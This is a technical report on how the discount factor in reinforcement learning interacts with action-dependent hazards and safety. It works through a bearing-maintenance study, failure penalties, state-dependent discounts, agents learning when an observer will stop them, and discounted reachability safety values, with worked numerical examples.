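A factory can make breakdowns less likely by servicing its machines. The hazard then depends on the agent's actions, so γ can no longer be read as the probability of surviving each step, and discounting can make the agent less safe. Servicing costs money now, while the breakdown it prevents may be far in the future, so a lower discount factor reduces the weight of the breakdown without reducing the weight of the servicing cost.

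### What preventing a failure is worth

Suppose a machine will fail in 1,000 steps, at a cost of 10,000. Preventing the failure is worth 10,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.43, to an agent with γ = 0.99, and about 3,680 to one with γ = 0.999. If prevention costs 25 and has to happen now, only the agent with γ = 0.999 would pay for it.

The agent with γ = 0.99 can still behave sensibly if it can wait. Once the failure is less than about 600 steps away, preventing it is worth more than 25. The agent is therefore most likely to neglect prevention that has to happen early, as with a protective coating that a manufacturer can apply only before installation.

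Discounting also reduces the value of avoiding an immediate risk. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and faces a one-off 5% chance of being stopped after the current step. Its later rewards are worth γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.9. Removing the risk is worth 5% of that, or 4.95 and 0.45 respectively. If a precaution lowers the current reward by 1, the agent should take it at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9.

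Under the survival reading, γ = 0.9 means a background hazard of 10% per step. An agent that will probably stop soon gains little by avoiding an extra 5% risk. Skipping maintenance is therefore correct if the background hazard really is 10%, but if it is 1%, the agent gives up 4.95 in expected reward to save 1. A designer who lowers γ to guard against unknown dangers makes the agent less willing to give up reward to avoid known ones.

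### Six bearings and one repair crew

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) found in *Planning or Learning* that agents trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, hardly maintained their machines. The simulation uses recordings of six real bearings that ran until they failed, which took between 515 and 2,803 steps of 10 seconds each. One crew can service one bearing per step. Each service costs 25 and makes the bearing as good as new, while a running bearing costs 1 per step. The agents know how much life each bearing has left. Each simulation lasts 8,000 steps.

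Lee and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning and PPO, both at γ = 0.99, and compared them with a planner that searches 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule without failures. The table gives the total cost, with the average number of failures in brackets. The no-maintenance column was calculated for this report.

| Cost of one failure | No maintenance | Planner | Deep Q-learning | PPO |
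|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) |
| 500 | 10,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) |
| 1,000 | 13,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) |
| 5,000 | 37,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) |
| 10,000 | 67,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 66,856 (5.7) | 54,780 (1.2) |

A simple rule, servicing any bearing with less than 25% of its life left, also prevented every failure but cost 231,336. Under the study's cost formula, that total implies about 7,600 services. The rule as described should need fewer than 70, so its implementation may contain an error.

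Lee and colleagues suggest that deep Q-learning neglects maintenance because the failures lie far beyond its effective horizon of 100 steps. They call this "a plausible heuristic explanation rather than a formal proof" and list other possible causes, such as errors in the agent's value estimates and the way it explores.

Lee and colleagues' own results count against the horizon explanation. At γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, and four of the six bearings fail before then. Yet with failures costing 10,000, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 only reduced the average number of failures from 5.7 to 5.3. When the agent saw a coarser description of each bearing's health, the number rose from 5.3 to 6.0. Lee and colleagues reply that late failures remain heavily discounted even at 0.999, but a failure costing 10,000 still has a discounted cost of about 6,000 at 515 steps and 600 at 2,803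 steps, far more than the price of a service.

The agent can also wait until a bearing is about to fail. At γ = 0.99, it then chooses between losing 10,000 and paying 25 for a service, plus later running costs with a discounted total of about 100. The best policy is therefore to service every bearing just before it would fail. PPO, with the same discount factor, had only 1.2 failures. Deep Q-learning probably failed to find the best policy for its own objective, perhaps because it encountered at most six failures in every 8,000 steps.

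When a failure cost 5,000 or less, the cheapest policy was to do no maintenance, because the simulation charges for running a bearing but not for the production lost after it fails. Keeping even the longest-lived bearing running for 8,000 steps costs 8,048, while letting it fail costs 2,803 plus the cost of the failure. The planner becomes cheaper than no maintenance only when a failure costs more than about 6,900. Lee and colleagues also saved several versions of each agent during training and kept the one with the lowest undiscounted cost, which favours skipping maintenance when a failure costs 5,000 or less, whatever the discount factor.

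Neglect was therefore a mistake at only one failure cost, 10,000, where deep Q-learning cost 36% more than the planner. The study is a good example of an agent accepting failures that its designer would want it to prevent, but weak evidence that discounting was the cause.

### Why one constant cannot represent the hazard

Fedus and colleagues call a hazard that depends on the policy "not simple to deal with". The difficulty is visible in the equation for the agent's values. Write h(s,a) for the chance that taking action a in state s stops the agent. The value of a state is then

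V(s) = max over actions of [r(s,a) + γ(1 − h(s,a)) × (average V of the next state)]

where the average is over the next states the agent might reach if it survives. If h is the same everywhere, γ(1−h) is a single number and works as an ordinary discount factor. Otherwise the right discount differs from one action to another.

Suppose a machine can run fast, earning 1 per step with a 5% chance of breaking after each step, or slowly, earning 0.8 per step with no chance of breaking. At γ = 0.99, the agent should run the machine slowly, because always running slowly is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.99), or 80, while always running fast is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.8.

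If the machine never breaks during training, running fast appears to be worth 1/(1−γ) and running slowly 0.8/(1−γ). The agent prefers to run fast at every discount factor, because lowering γ reduces both values by the same proportion. The adversary in a contamination set doesn't change this preference either, since it intervenes equally often at both speeds.

A lower γ can also make an agent choose the dangerous speed even when it accounts for the 5% hazard. At γ = 0.8, running fast is worth 4.17 and running slowly 4.00. The agent prefers running slowly only when γ is above about 0.83, so a designer who lowered it from 0.99 to 0.8 for extra safety would make the agent run fast instead.

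### Penalties for being stopped

A designer might instead penalise the agent whenever something stops it. As noted earlier, under a fixed hazard this favours shorter routes in tasks that end and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in tasks that don't. If the agent survives each step with probability γ and earns R for finishing after n steps, a penalty of C for stopping before the end makes the expected reward

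γⁿR − (1 − γⁿ)C = γⁿ(R + C) − C

The final −C is the same for every route, so the penalty has the same effect as adding C to the reward for finishing.

If the agent's actions affect the hazard, a penalty for breakdown gives it a reason to choose safer actions. In the machine example at γ = 0.8, any penalty above 0.8 makes running slowly the better choice. But the agent has to know that the machine can break, or see it break in training, because it never incurs the penalty in training if the machine never breaks there.

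Choosing the size of the penalty can also be hard. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path that sometimes left the vehicle's permitted lane. With a low penalty for violations, the vehicle stayed within its limits in only 1.8% of episodes, and its typical sideways error from the path was 0.53 metres. With a high penalty, it stayed within its limits in every episode, but the error rose to 1.11 metres.

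A larger penalty may also have little effect if the agent learns poorly. Lee and colleagues multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training. With failures costing 10,000, this reduced deep Q-learning's average from 5.7 failures to 4.7. They also tried requiring the agent to act whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. With this rule, it averaged 4.3 failures, but its total cost rose to 83,458. The agent still chose which bearing to service, so it could obey the rule by servicing the wrong one.

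### Discount factors that depend on the state and action

Another approach is to give each transition its own discount, as White (2016) does in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*. A discount of zero has the same effect on values as ending the episode, so one framework covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. For the machine, the discount would be 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 when it runs fast and 0.99 when it runs slowly, which gives the correct values.

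*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar formula from seven axioms about rational preferences. Its discount factor depends on the state and action, and can exceed 1 in places as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A chance of survival can't exceed 1, so the framework allows discount factors that hazard alone can't explain.

Pitis illustrates the need for a variable discount factor with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to routes that include jumps, and shows that no fixed discount factor fits all the values with one state per path. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps would make the low path worth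 −30 and the middle path −20, reversing their order.

Pitis also proves that some decision process with a fixed γ gives the correct value for the best policy. This is consistent with the machine example because that process can have different rewards. If the machine has a discount of 0.99 at both speeds, the reward for running fast has to fall from 1 to −2.96. Running fast once and slowly ever after is then worth −2.96 + 0.99 × 80 = 76.2, the same as the true value, 1 + 0.9405 × 80.

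However, the designer needs to know both the 5% hazard and the value of the best policy, 80, to calculate −2.96. The new rewards also give the wrong values for worse policies. Always running fast appears to be worth −296, but its true value is 16.8.

### Learning when someone will stop the agent

If nobody knows the hazard in advance, the agent may be able to learn it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider an agent that an observer can stop, such as a self-driving car whose passenger becomes uncomfortable. Each action has a hidden cost. The costs add up over the episode, and the chance of being stopped at the next step is

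1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far))

where b determines how tolerant the observer is. With b = 4.6, the chance is 1% when the total cost is zero, 7% when it is 2 and 35% when it is 4. The hazard therefore depends on what the agent has already done as well as what it does now. Some actions can have negative costs, which make the observer more patient.

If every cost is zero, the chance of being stopped never changes, and the model reduces to ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99. (The paper gives the discount factor as the chance of being stopped, which would be 0.01. It should be the chance of continuing.)

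The agent never sees the costs, only whether the observer stops it. It estimates the costs by finding the values that best explain both the steps where it was stopped and the steps where it wasn't. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. In their practical algorithm, neural networks estimate the costs, and the discount factor falls when the predicted chance of being stopped rises.

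The tests of the algorithm used a driving game, MinAtar (a set of simplified Atari games), and records of people stopping a driving agent. The algorithm did significantly better than the alternatives tested, including penalising the agent directly for being stopped. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from experience how a hazard depends on its actions.

However, the algorithm is optimistic by design. It trains several cost networks and uses the lowest estimate, so the agent treats unfamiliar actions as safer than its data suggest. This encourages exploration, and the agent learns that an action is dangerous when the observer stops it. That may be acceptable if a passenger stops the agent by taking over the steering, but not if a crash stops it.

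### Safety values and a discount that moves towards 1

A robot can also learn a separate value for safety. Let ℓ(x) be a signal that rises above zero when the robot violates a safety limit in state x. The safety value is the highest signal that the robot will ever reach under its policy, so a positive value means that it will eventually violate the limit. This value satisfies

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(next state)}

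Any sufficiently large constant also solves this equation, so repeated updates may never correct an estimate that is too high. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version:

V(x) = (1−γ)ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(next state)}

Here γ is the chance that the episode continues. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, but that solution can classify a robot as safe when it is certain to fall. Suppose the signal is −1 until the robot falls in n steps, and 1 from then on. The discounted safety value is then −1 + 2γⁿ, which is positive, indicating danger, only if γⁿ is above ½. At γ = 0.9, the value is positive only if the fall is at most 6 steps away. The limit is 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999.

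Fisac and colleagues deal with this by raising γ towards 1 during training, the opposite of what designers do when they lower it for robustness. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for changing the meaning of the safety value, and proposes one that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robust version of the discounted equation, in which an adversary chooses the worst disturbance at each step, but the designer still has to specify which disturbances are possible.

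In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) define safety as the probability of never violating a limit. Their discounted version is the probability of no violation before a random stop, which comes with probability 1−γ after each step. A lower γ therefore gives the robot less time to fail. A policy with a 1% chance of a violation at every step will almost surely violate the limit at some point, yet its discounted safety is 0.92 at γ = 0.9, 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and 0.09 at γ = 0.999. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted value of any policy approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1.

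*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested safety values on a humanoid robot. Its method looks a random number of steps ahead, 100 on average, and uses the worst signal along the way. In a simulation on flat ground, it classed 0.2% of doomed states as safe, compared with 49% for the method of Fisac and colleagues with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. When the new method looked only one step ahead, its error rate was 47%, so most of the improvement came from the longer look-ahead.

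Chen and colleagues also varied δ, which controls how often the method uses its estimate of what happens after the look-ahead. Lowering δ has a similar effect to discounting more steeply. When they lowered it from 0.99 to 0.9, the share of doomed states classed as safe rose from 0.2% to 7.8%.

On the real robot, a short look-ahead did slightly better when the researchers pushed the robot. A version that looked 2 steps ahead on average classed 18.8% of doomed states as safe, compared with 20.3% for the version that looked 100 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that long predictions learned in simulation are less reliable with noisy sensors. When they threw balls at the robot, the short look-ahead did much worse, classing 48% of doomed states as safe compared with 31% for the long one.

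Discounting can also encourage a quick recovery from danger. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy whose value is βᴺ, where β is the discount factor, if it reaches a known safe region in N steps, and zero if it violates a limit first. Since β is below 1, faster recoveries are worth more. Their full system then allows only actions after which the backup policy can still recover. The system violated no limits in 10,000 episodes of the lane task, with the same 0.53-metre error as the low-penalty agents. The safety guarantee comes from the known equations of motion and doesn't depend on the choice of β.

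Li and colleagues tested their agents on tasks not used in training. A simulated HalfCheetah robot learned to run at 100 different target speeds and then had to match 30 new ones without exceeding a speed limit. It almost never exceeded the limit, even when the target was above it. But the limit was the same in every task, so the robot had already trained under it and only the target speed was new.

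None of these methods can identify a hazard that is missing from both the agent's data and the designer's model. If the machine never breaks in training, an agent that learns the chance of stopping will estimate it as close to zero at both speeds, and will run the machine fast. At γ = 0.99, running fast is better only if the hazard is below about 0.25% per step. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 fast steps without a breakdown, and those steps would provide no evidence about a fault that develops after training.
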